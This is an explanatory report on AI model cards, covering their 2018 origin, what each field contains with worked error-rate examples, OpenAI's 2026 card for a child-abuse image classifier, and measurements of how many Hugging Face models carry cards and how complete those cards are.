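# Model cards: what they contain, how widely they are used, and how they compare with assessments of whole AI systems

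## What a model card is and why it was proposed

A model card is a short document that describes what a single trained AI model is for, how its developers tested it, how well it performed and where it fails. The developer usually writes the card and publishes it with the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper by Mitchell, Wu and seven colleagues, introduced the format. Eight of the nine worked at Google and the other at the University of Toronto. They posted the paper in October 2018 and presented it in January 2019 at a conference in Atlanta on fairness, accountability and transparency.

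A programmer who needs software to sort photographs can download a ready-made model from a public site such as Hugging Face and read its card to decide whether it suits the job. A December 2025 memorandum from the US budget office requires federal agencies to request "Model, system, and/or data cards" from companies that sell them large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots), as the law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. A regulator can use a card as the starting point for an investigation. Mitchell and her co-authors also intended cards to help people whom a model has misjudged and who want grounds for a complaint.

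### A model and a system

An AI model is the trained component alone, while an AI system is one or more models together with the data feeds, software, safeguards, interface and people around them. In an online shop, for example, a model might take a customer's past purchases and return a score for each item in the catalogue, which the customer never sees. Other software feeds the model live data about what people are clicking on, moves paid promotions up the list and lays out the page. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) use a similar recommender as an example in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, and note that the business rules ultimately determine what happens to the model's output. Even if a model card reports the model's accuracy correctly, the customer could still see a page of paid promotions.

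The same distinction applies to better-known products. When ChatGPT first appeared, GPT-3.5 was the model and ChatGPT was the system. One model can also serve several systems. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report from the US telecommunications agency, reproduces an example from Meta's engineers in which a classifier that predicts what is in an image might help to flag harmful content or to choose posts that a user would enjoy. The classifier could have the same error rate and the same model card in both uses, but a wrong label may take down a legitimate post in the first and would only show someone a dull post in the second.

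European law distinguishes models from systems in much the same way. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act says that models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. They need further components, "for example a user interface", to become systems. The European Commission applies this distinction to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. It concludes that an agent will typically count as a system because it will usually have some form of interface.

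The boundary between a model and a system is less clear than this suggests. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model, many of them vague about the boundary between the two. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure of the calculation), and that everything else belongs to the system. It is harder to say whether the system includes people. Under a 2019 account from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, the bank staff who approve or refuse a loan could count as part of a credit-scoring system.

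Courts have already had to decide whether to blame an application's developers or the developer of the underlying model. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the model's developer because it found that components of the application outside the model had elicited the output, so a description of the model alone would not have settled the case.

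### Errors that came to light after release

The proposal grew out of problems with commercial face-analysis software. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that face recognition products failed to detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru, who later co-wrote the model card paper, measured the problem in *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). They put together a set of photographs balanced by gender and skin type and ran three commercial gender classifiers on it. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

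An average can hide a gap of that size. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the subjects in one existing benchmark, or image set that developers use to test such software, and 86.2% in another. Suppose that a classifier errs on 35% of darker-skinned women and 1% of everybody else, and that 5% of the test photographs show darker-skinned women. The average error is then 0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.7%, so a developer who looks only at the average sees a product that is right about 97% of the time.

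Mitchell and colleagues point to similar biases in criminal justice software and in filters for toxic comments. They write that these errors surfaced only after the models were in use and people harmed by them had reported what happened. Customers had little chance of finding out sooner, because models came with little or no documentation of their performance, intended uses or likely pitfalls.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes releasing each model with a record of one to two pages, organised under nine headings. The central part is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. The paper also calls for results for combinations of groups, and uses a lawsuit to explain why. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women, and lost. The judges observed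 that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so separate counts by sex and by race looked acceptable even though there were no jobs for Black women. Similarly, a face classifier can pass separate checks by sex and by race but still perform poorly on Black women.

The card's other purpose is to discourage people from using a model for something it wasn't built to do. The developer therefore has to list the intended uses, along with unintended ones that people might be tempted to try.

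Mitchell and colleagues also expected that filling in a card would change what developers do. They cite Perspective API, a Google-owned service that scores comments for toxicity. Users noticed that its first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the team later released a version with more even results. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the team might have caught some of this earlier if a card had been a standard part of each launch. That is a plausible guess, but the paper supports the format with two sample cards and does not include a trial of whether a card changes anyone's decisions.

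### One document, many readers

The intended readers in the 2018 paper include machine-learning practitioners, developers of rival models, programmers who build products on a model's predictions, policymakers, organisations considering a purchase, people who want to adapt a model, and the individuals it affects. These readers need different information. In *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, a report that Mitchell co-wrote, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a data scientist who needs performance metrics, a compliance officer who looks for the licence and the provenance, and a consumer who mainly wants to know whether the predictions are fair. They suggest writing different versions for different audiences, although this makes cards harder to compare.

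The proposal did not settle who a card is for. When the NTIA collected public comments on AI accountability, Hugging Face described the reader as a model's prospective user. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, had experts and trained members of the community in mind. The US Chamber of Commerce thought the "average person" should be able to understand such a document. Researchers at Berkeley told the agency that long cards and audit results, though important, were not meeting the needs of users or affected people. A two-page limit makes this conflict worse because details added for a compliance officer leave less room for what other readers need.

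### What the authors borrowed

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that little in the format was new. The closest precedent is the electronics datasheet. Capacitor manufacturers, for example, publish a sheet for each part listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and engineers use these sheets to choose parts. The section of a card on unsuitable uses is based on the warning labels on food and toys. The case for reporting results separately by group came from car safety and medicine. Engineers began to use crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs that companies had tested only on men led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required trial results broken down by age, race and gender.

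A regulator or standards body backed these precedents, but not the model card. The drug rule came from a regulator with the power to enforce it. Electronics datasheets rest on international standards that specify which tests a component must undergo, and close to 20,000 experts participate in the body responsible for those standards. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that machine learning had neither standard stress tests nor a standard format for reporting them. They supplied a format, but there were still no standard tests and no one to check them. They also cautioned that a card's accuracy would depend on the integrity of whoever wrote it.

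Medicine also had a closer precedent for the model card. In *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, Collins, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) published the TRIPOD statement, a checklist of 22 items for researchers who report a statistical model that estimates a patient's risk of disease. They wrote it because existing reports were poor. One review of 47 papers on new cancer models had found insufficient information on every aspect of how the researchers built them. The checklist covers only what a paper must contain, and they describe it as "not a quality assessment tool". A researcher can complete all 22 items for a useless model, but a careful reader will then be able to tell that the model is useless. A 27-item version that also covers machine learning replaced the checklist in 2024.

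Two proposals from 2018 cover the data instead of the model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected it and what others should use it for. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) covers collections of speech and writing in a similar way, with particular attention to who the speakers and annotators were and which variety of a language they used. Mitchell and colleagues meant model cards to complement such documents, and also mentioned IBM's Factsheets format.

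Gebru and colleagues drew a lesson from electronics that applies equally to model cards: a finished device may behave very differently from any of its parts. A small variation that looks harmless in a part on its own can have serious consequences in the finished circuit, so electronics engineers test the whole circuit after reading the datasheets for its parts.

### Documentation, evaluation, audit and assurance

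Documentation is a written account of a model or system, normally by the people who built it. Evaluation measures how well it works. For medical prediction models, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) divides evaluation into whether the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not, whether its estimated risks match the rates doctors observe, and whether it is useful in clinical decisions. An audit is an examination against stated criteria and, in the strict sense, is done by someone independent of the organisation being examined. System-level assurance means gathering and judging evidence that a whole AI system, in its setting, meets stated requirements.

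In the online shop, the documentation would be the page listing the recommendation model's purpose and test scores. An engineer could evaluate the model by hiding some past purchases and counting how often it ranks them near the top. An outside auditor might check whether the shop labels paid placements as its own policy requires. Assurance would require someone to consider all of this, along with the live data feed, the fallback if that feed breaks and the staff who can override the rankings, and then judge whether the evidence is good enough.

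A model card is a document that contains the results of an evaluation. It gives the developer's account of that evaluation, which others may not have repeated.

Outsiders can audit a system without using its model card. *Saving Face* (2020) describes tests that auditors ran on face-analysis services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai through the companies' own online interfaces. Earlier public audits had covered Microsoft's and Amazon's gender classifiers, and both companies had since released new versions and cited improvements. Clarifai's gender classifier had not been covered, and it showed notably larger differences between groups. This pattern is what one would expect if publicity led companies to reduce such differences, but three companies are too few to prove that it did.

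*PASTA* (2026), a proposal for checking AI systems against several policies at once, identifies documentation as the primary source of evidence in most regulatory audits. Any errors and gaps in the documents carry over into the audit. Chmielinski and colleagues, who want documentation to be mandatory, still call it "necessary but not sufficient for accountability". *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that model cards give companies the core facts about a model they build into a product, but not the information they need about risks in the system around it. Regulators, buyers and hospitals need to know how far they can rely on a card and what an assessment of the whole system would add.

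## What a model card contains, field by field

Mitchell and colleagues divide a model card into nine parts: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Developers can adapt the list to their model, and in practice many leave parts blank. The paper includes completed cards for two classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. One detects smiles in photographs of faces, and the other is the toxicity classifier behind Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit developed in 2017.

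### Model details

The developer starts by stating who built the model and when, its type and version, how it was trained, what licence covers it and where to send questions. Readers can use the builder's name to spot a possible conflict of interest, the date to judge roughly which techniques and data were available, and the version number to check whether a known bug affects their copy. An entry such as "Version 2.1, March 2026, fixes a fault in 2.0 with rotated images" is more useful than "Latest version", which doesn't identify a copy downloaded a year ago.

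According to the smile card, the developers further trained a face-recognition neural network to identify smiling faces. An engineer can infer from this that weaknesses in the original network may have carried over.

Companies can leave information out of this part of the card. Mitchell and colleagues write that it is not a "requirement to compromise private information or reveal proprietary training techniques", and they expected companies to disclose different amounts from academic groups. That probably made the format easier for companies to accept. But when a card has no information on training, a reader can't tell whether the developer is keeping it secret or never recorded it.

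### Intended use

In the intended use field, the developer lists the model's main uses and users, followed by uses that are out of scope. A plant recognition model, for example, might be for plants worldwide or only for those of the Pacific Northwest, and a gardener in Spain needs to know which. The paper gives an example of an out-of-scope entry that a programmer can check with one line of code: "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes).

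The smile card lists uses such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs, describing pictures to blind people and finding the smiling photographs in a collection. It rules out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only whether a face looked as though it was smiling. Including the reason makes this a good entry, because a company that wants to measure whether its customers are happy can see that the training data contained no information about happiness. The toxicity card limits the classifier to helping human moderators and giving feedback to people who write comments, and excludes fully automated moderation and judgements about particular individuals.

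The card for Hugging Face's *stable diffusion safety checker*, which filters an image generator's output, is much less helpful. The downstream use entry is "More information needed". The out-of-scope entry usefully names the software library that the filter works with, but then warns users not to create "hostile or alienating environments for people" with it. That warning would fit almost any model and gives a programmer no idea which images the filter is likely to miss.

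### Factors

A factor is anything that might make the model work better or worse. Mitchell and colleagues divide factors into groups of people, instruments (such as the camera or microphone that captured the input) and the environment. Face detection, for instance, is often less accurate in low light or humid air.

The developer lists the factors that could matter and the factors that the tests covered, and explains any difference between the two lists. On the smile card, the factors that could matter are gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. The tests covered only gender and age because the photographs had no labels for the rest. The face classifier used to introduce model cards was therefore not tested by skin type, even though the format grew out of research on darker-skinned women's faces. The card discloses this gap, which an entry such as "tested on a diverse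 range of users" would have hidden, so a reader with a racially mixed user base knows to test by skin type before using the model.

Readers also need to know who assigned people to groups. Mitchell and colleagues recommend labels that people chose for themselves, or else labels that the developer clearly marks as other people's perceptions. The smile card uses the second kind, from annotators who looked at each photograph and recorded the person as male or female and as young or old.

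For the toxicity card, the testers grouped comments by the people they mention, using words for sexual orientation, gender identity and race. The tests therefore show whether the classifier treats comments about gay people differently, but not whether it rates comments as more toxic when the writer is gay or uses a particular dialect.

### Metrics and the four error rates

Under metrics, the developer explains which measures of performance the card reports and why. A classifier that gives yes-or-no answers can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. This table, known as a confusion matrix, gives each outcome a name:

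| | Classifier flags the item | Classifier does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is a true case** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **Item is not a true case** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Four error rates follow from the counts in the table:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of items that are not true cases but that the classifier flags anyway.
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of true cases that it misses.
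- False discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP), the share of its flags that are wrong.
- False omission rate = FN / (FN + TN), the share of unflagged items that are in fact true cases.

Many cards report recall and precision instead of the corresponding error rates. Recall, or the detection rate, is 1 minus the false negative rate, and precision is 1 minus the false discovery rate.

Different people care about different errors. In the paper's example of a surveillance system, the operators want a low false negative rate so that they miss few people, while the people under surveillance want a low false positive rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all four error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized. Some formal definitions of fairness compare these rates across groups. A classifier satisfies "equality of opportunity" if its false negative rate is the same for every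 group, and "equality of odds" if its false positive rate is also the same.

It is easy to confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate, since both count false positives. Even the smile card gets this wrong: it describes the false discovery rate as a fraction of the negative predictions, when it is a fraction of the positive ones. The difference matters because the false discovery rate depends on how common true cases are. Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, and that two organisations each run it on 10,000 items:

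| | Half of the items are true cases | 1% of the items are true cases |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 5,000 | 100 |
| True cases flagged (90%) | 4,500 | 90 |
| Other items | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Other items flagged (5%) | 250 | 495 |
| All flags | 4,750 | 585 |
| False discovery rate | 250 / 4,750 ≈ 5% | 495 / 585 ≈ 85% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but about one in 20 flags is wrong in the first organisation and about 17 in 20 are wrong in the second. A developer who tested the model on a balanced set of items and reported only a precision of 95% would badly mislead the second organisation.

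Readers can redo this sum for their own setting if they know what share of their items, *p*, are true cases:

False discovery rate = FPR × (1 − *p*) / [FPR × (1 − *p*) + (1 − FNR) × *p*]

FPR and FNR here are the false positive and false negative rates, so a card needs to include both, and a single accuracy figure can't replace them. In the second organisation, the classifier labels about 95% of items correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would get 99% right.

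The developer should also state the decision threshold. Most classifiers produce a score, and the threshold is the score at which a "no" becomes a "yes". Raising it reduces false positives but makes the classifier miss more true cases, so error rates reported without a threshold may not apply to the reader's own setup. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that online cards include a slider so readers can see how the error rates change with the threshold. The smile card uses a threshold of 0.5, at which all four error rates are between 4% and 14%.

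The last item under metrics is uncertainty. The smile card gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated by bootstrap resampling. This means drawing many new test sets at random from the original one, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and calculating the error rate on each. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is one common form of the interval. Intervals matter most for small groups. If a classifier misses 18 of 100 true cases, its real false negative rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 26%. If it misses 180 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 16% to 20%.

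### Evaluation data and training data

The figures also depend on the test data. In the evaluation data field, the developer names the datasets, explains why it chose them, and describes any preprocessing, meaning changes made to the data before the test. If the developer removes every photograph without a human face, for example, the results won't show how the model handles those photographs.

Mitchell and colleagues want the evaluation data to include public datasets, so that other people can repeat the test, and difficult cases as well as typical ones. For a model intended for a workplace with a fairly uniform staff, they suggest one test set that matches the staff and another with children, elderly people and others who might walk in. "Tested on internal data" is a poor entry because nobody outside the company can repeat the test or judge whether the data resembles their own.

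The model in the smile card was trained on one portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and tested on another. The card describes this choice of data as a basic proof of concept. Anyone can repeat the test, but both portions consist of celebrities, so the error rates may not hold for the family snapshots suggested by the card's intended uses.

The toxicity card uses artificial comments. The testers wrote template sentences and inserted different identity words into them, so that two comments might differ only in whether the person is "gay" or "tall". Real comments that mention certain groups are disproportionately abusive, so it would be hard to tell whether a classifier was reacting to the word or to the abuse around it.

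Mitchell and colleagues say the developer should ideally describe the training data in as much detail as the evaluation data. When this is impossible, for instance because the data is proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement, they ask for at least basic information about how the data is distributed across groups, along with any other details that could reveal likely biases.

Their own toxicity card doesn't quite meet this standard. It says the training data is proprietary and includes comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, which crowdworkers labelled as toxic or not. It defines a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive a reader out of the discussion. That definition is useful because a moderator who wants to remove polite misinformation can see that this is the wrong tool. But the card doesn't report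 how many of the comments mentioned gay people or any other group, or how often the labellers called those comments toxic. Readers could have used those figures to anticipate the classifier's best-known fault.

### Quantitative analyses

This part contains the results for single factors, such as age, and for combinations, such as age and sex together. The combinations can expose a problem that separate counts hide, as in the General Motors lawsuit. Suppose that a smile detector has these false negative rates, and that each of the four groups contains the same number of smiling people:

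| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Younger | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| All ages | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The classifier misses the smiles of older men and younger women nine times as often as those of everyone else, but only the four figures in the middle of the table show this. A card that reported results only by sex would show 10% for both men and women, and one that reported them only by age would show 10% for both older and younger people.

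Combined results are less precise because each additional factor divides the test set into smaller groups. If 1,000 smiling faces are split evenly among four groups, each rate is based on 250 faces. Dividing them further by five skin types would leave 50 in each group, and the confidence intervals would be very wide. A developer who wants to report many combinations therefore needs a much larger test set.

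On the real smile card, the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, meaning that many of the older men the model labelled as smiling were not. Men as a whole also had a higher false negative rate than women. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may be a poor choice for a diverse group of people, and that more training on photographs of older men might help. They think it would work best where finding smiles matters more than correctly identifying when people aren't smiling, as in an app that picks out fun moments from an album.

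The result for older men could mean that the model is worse at classifying their faces, or that fewer of the older men in CelebA were smiling, which raises the false discovery rate in the same way as in the 1% column above. Printing all four error rates is useful because readers can tell these explanations apart by comparing the false positive and false negative rates, which don't depend on how many people smile.

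The toxicity card reports a different measure, called pinned AUC. Ordinary AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't require a threshold. A perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. To calculate pinned AUC for one group, testers mix the comments that mention that group with a background sample of comments about all groups, then calculate the AUC of the mixture. If the classifier gives high scores to harmless comments containing "gay", those comments will score higher than some of the toxic ones in the background sample, and the pinned AUC for "gay" will fall.

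Mitchell and colleagues ran this test on versions 1 and 5 of the classifier. Version 1 did badly on several words, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 was much more even, which matched what users had noticed. A customer who had read only the version 1 card would have had a badly outdated picture of version 5, and the researchers conclude that developers should update the card with every release.

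It is less clear how much version 5 improved at classifying real comments. The card warns that the templates cover only a small set of very specific sentences, and a classifier might handle those well but still misclassify the longer, stranger comments people write online.

Later developers have run into similar trouble. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes how the company reduced bias in a moderation model by adding template sentences to the training data. The same insulting sentence was labelled hateful when its subject was a demographic group and safe when its subject was an object, such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 such examples to an earlier version raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where the score summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and 1 is perfect. Readers of such a card should check whether the test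 also used template sentences, because a model can learn the templates without getting better at anything else.

### Ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations

Developers use the ethical considerations section to explain whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could affect decisions about health or safety, what harm it might do and to whom, and what they did to reduce the risk. If they can't estimate how likely or severe a harm is, Mitchell and colleagues want them to record that they considered it and don't know. Developers can also mention an outside review board or tests with a particular community.

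The ethical considerations field is probably the easiest to fill with words that mean little. The toxicity card lists five values that guide the team (community, transparency, inclusivity, privacy and topic-neutrality), which give a customer nothing to act on. The next sentence is more useful. It says that, for privacy reasons, the classifier ignores a user's history when it scores a comment. A moderator can therefore expect the same insult to get the same score whether or not the user has a record of abuse, and will need other software to apply any rule about repeat offenders. The smile card's entry is even less informative. It says that the photographs show public figures and that no new information about them was inferred, but it doesn't mention anyone whom a smile detector could harm.

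Caveats and recommendations cover whatever the other parts left out, such as missing groups, further tests and the ideal dataset for evaluating the model. A good entry is specific enough to help the reader decide what to test next, unlike a general warning that the model may make mistakes. The smile card notes that the data has only two values for gender and doesn't record race or skin type, which earlier research had linked to uneven errors. It then describes a better test set, with labels for skin type, camera and lighting.

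### OpenAI's 2026 card for a child-safety classifier

Both original cards describe small models from 2018 or earlier. Leading developers now issue much longer reports with their large general-purpose models, but they still publish cards for narrow tools. OpenAI (2026) published one on 16 November for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Platforms have long detected known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of material that investigators have verified. That method can't recognise new images, so platforms also use classifiers to estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse.

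Until then, no developer had published a card for such a classifier. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had called for one in April in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, which explained why none existed. Fewer than five commercial products could detect new abuse images, so developers faced little competitive pressure to disclose anything. The images are illegal to possess in most countries, which makes testing difficult. And no company wanted to be the first to publish imperfect figures.

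They also showed why even a basic entry like "model type" can matter. Some classifiers learn from confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. This lets the developer avoid handling illegal material, but these classifiers can miss a picture in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. Buyers usually couldn't find out which kind they were getting.

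OpenAI's card covers most of the nine parts, although under different headings. It has sections on the architecture, the composition and handling of the data, the training, the intended uses and the known limitations. The evaluation sections cover tests on a fixed set of images, tests on live traffic, trials by partner companies and performance by demographic group. The card has no separate heading for ethical considerations, but it has a section on fitting the classifier into a wider child-safety system, which the 2018 format doesn't include.

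The demographic results show a large gap in detection rates. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images of Black children and 10% to 16% of the images of each other group. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse images of Black children are two and a half to four times as likely to escape detection as those of other children.

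Chance may account for part of that gap if only a few of the test images were tagged as showing Black children, since error rates for small groups are uncertain. The gap could also partly reflect another difference between the groups, such as age. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), a post by a non-profit that makes safety software, notes that the card also reports weaker performance on the youngest children. If a larger share of the images tagged as Black showed very young children, some of the racial gap would be due to age. Results for race and age combined would help show whether this happened, as in the smile detector example. Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories are a poor measure of what people look like, which makes it harder to work out what the classifier is getting wrong.

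OpenAI also published figures from live use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. The company's other claim, that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, follows from that estimate. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and find the same 100, so precision would rise from 10% to 19%. If 400 of the original 1,000 had shown abuse, precision would rise from 40% to 77%. Both cases fit the announcement, but they would mean very different workloads for the people who review the flags.

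Three partner companies also reported results, each measuring something different. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which measures precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which measures recall. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That figure depends on both the classifier and the company's rules for banning people, so it shouldn't be compared with the other two.

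A platform that wants to use the classifier will still need its own figures. ROOST notes that the card explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, the same base-rate effect as in the 1% example. Abuse images are presumably far rarer among ordinary uploads than in a test set, so a larger share of the flags will be wrong. According to the card, OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video, so a video platform would have to do that itself.

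Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Mitchell, welcome the card because platforms can use it to set thresholds and decide when a person should look at an image. They also argue that researchers can see where to focus their efforts, and that the field may eventually agree on standard measures. They credit OpenAI with revealing the racial gap but expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. Since no competitor has published comparable results, nobody can tell whether other classifiers do better or worse on Black children. A company that chose a rival product because of the 61.3% figure might unknowingly end up with a larger gap.

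Some of these supporters have ties to the format or the classifier. Mitchell invented the format with colleagues, and another of the authors, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which connected the classifier to its free review software on launch day. Still, they highlighted the most damaging figure on the card, and their reasons for wanting it published don't depend on the classifier being good.

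One objection to publishing a classifier's weaknesses is that it could help offenders evade the classifier. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that security experts generally advise against relying on secrecy. They recommend several layers of protection instead. For example, a platform that knows its classifier is weak on certain images can send more of them to human reviewers. Their argument is convincing for platforms that have reviewers, but less so for a small site that relies on the classifier alone. However, OpenAI approves only organisations that can review what the classifier flags and report it.

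Outsiders also can't repeat the tests. Mitchell and colleagues wanted public evaluation data for that purpose, but nobody can publish a dataset of child abuse images. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of such material, using restricted data from past cases. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body like the Center keep a secure test set and run every developer's classifier on it. Developers would get results for their cards in a standard format, broken down by type of content and demographic group, without seeing the images. OpenAI's card also calls for shared, independent tests.

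## How many models have cards and how complete the cards are

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card. An explicit licence accompanied 85.0% of the models and 75.2% had safety-specific content, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids.

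The licence rarely fills that gap. About 61% of the models used permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use. The 21.2% also leaves out the policy for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, because Qwen's cards and licences don't mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving them out seems right in a study of cards, since a programmer who reads only the card wouldn't learn that the policy exists.

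Cards for popular models are better at helping people run a model than at helping them decide whether to use it. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 such cards and found example code in 17. A keyword check found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. With so few cards, the true share of popular models' cards that contain such material could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 84%.

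Mehraj, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AI Model Cards*, read a larger set in full. In April 2025 they collected 90 cards for the most popular or trending models on four model hubs (public sites that host models): 50 from Hugging Face, 20 from Kaggle, and 10 each from Nvidia's and Google's catalogues. Intended use appeared in 69 cards, though often as instructions for running the model. Only 39 described the training data and 38 the limitations. While 34 cards mentioned some kind of risk, only four described what the developer had done to reduce it. Five cards, all from Hugging Face, were nearly empty.

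### The hub as a whole

Most models on a hub are not popular, and they have much less documentation. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that Hugging Face hosted 74,970 model repositories (folders that hold a model's files) on 1 October 2022, and that 32,111 of them had a card. These counts give a share of 42.8%, which matches one of the paper's captions, but the paper's text gives 44.2%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

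Liang and colleagues then used software to search the headings and text of every card for keywords that identify its sections. For example, they took a mention of CO2 as a sign of a section on environmental impact. The table gives the share of cards with each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
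| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |
| Average length of card | 191 words | 521 words |

These percentages leave out models without a card. If 17.4% of cards had a limitations section, only about 7% of all models on the site had one. Even among the top 100, fewer than half the cards had an evaluation section. Across the site, evaluation sections tended to report averages over a whole test set instead of separate results for each group.

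The gaps were widening at the time. After allowing for the type of model, the share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section fell by about 0.3. The share with an environmental impact section also rose slightly, but mostly because two model-building tools generate part of the card automatically. Of the 639 cards with such a section, 542 contained standard text from these tools.

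Automatically generated text makes later counts hard to compare. In mid-2024, two groups of researchers measured how often developers on Hugging Face documented risks, with very different results. *RiskRAG* (2025) reports that about 64,000 of 450,000 cards (14%) had a section related to risk. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) reports information on risks or limitations for only 2.2% of 456,545 models that were ready for use.

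Placeholder text probably explains much of the difference. Some tools create a card from a template and leave a phrase such as "More information needed" under each heading. Chakraborti and colleagues removed these phrases before counting. They also included models without cards in their total, which lowers the percentage further, but they found less risk documentation than Liang's team even after adjusting for this. The *RiskRAG* figures also support the placeholder explanation, since only 2,672 of the 64,000 risk sections were unique, which means the average text appeared on about 24 cards.

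In Chakraborti and colleagues' count, 15.9% of models had information on evaluation, more than had information on risks. About one model in 1,000 had information on all three of evaluation, risks and carbon emissions.

Estimates of completeness depend heavily on the sample and the software used, as two further counts show. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which 32% specified a licence and 14% disclosed their training datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers 97,940 models, of which 73% had an entry for licences, 39% for datasets, 17% for technical limitations and 10% for safety risks. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system, and software can fill in part of it from model cards.

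The bill-of-materials figures also include a share of exactly 0% for intended use. That can't describe what the cards contain, since people regularly find intended uses when they read them. The software presumably couldn't extract that information or had nowhere to put it. A company that relies on such a list to check its models would see a blank field even when the developer had carefully described the intended use.

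### What a keyword count measures

A keyword search can show that a word appears in a card, but not that the statement around it is true or would help anyone choose a model.

Chae and colleagues measured safety content by searching for words from a list based on a classification of AI risks by NIST, the US standards agency. The second most common category was information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with matches in 256 of the 500 popular models. Fewer cards probably discuss these weapons, because any word that begins with "capabilit" counts towards the category, including "capabilities" in a card that advertises "strong multilingual capabilities". The same phrase also counts as information security, and an instruction to set up a Python "environment" counts as environmental impact.

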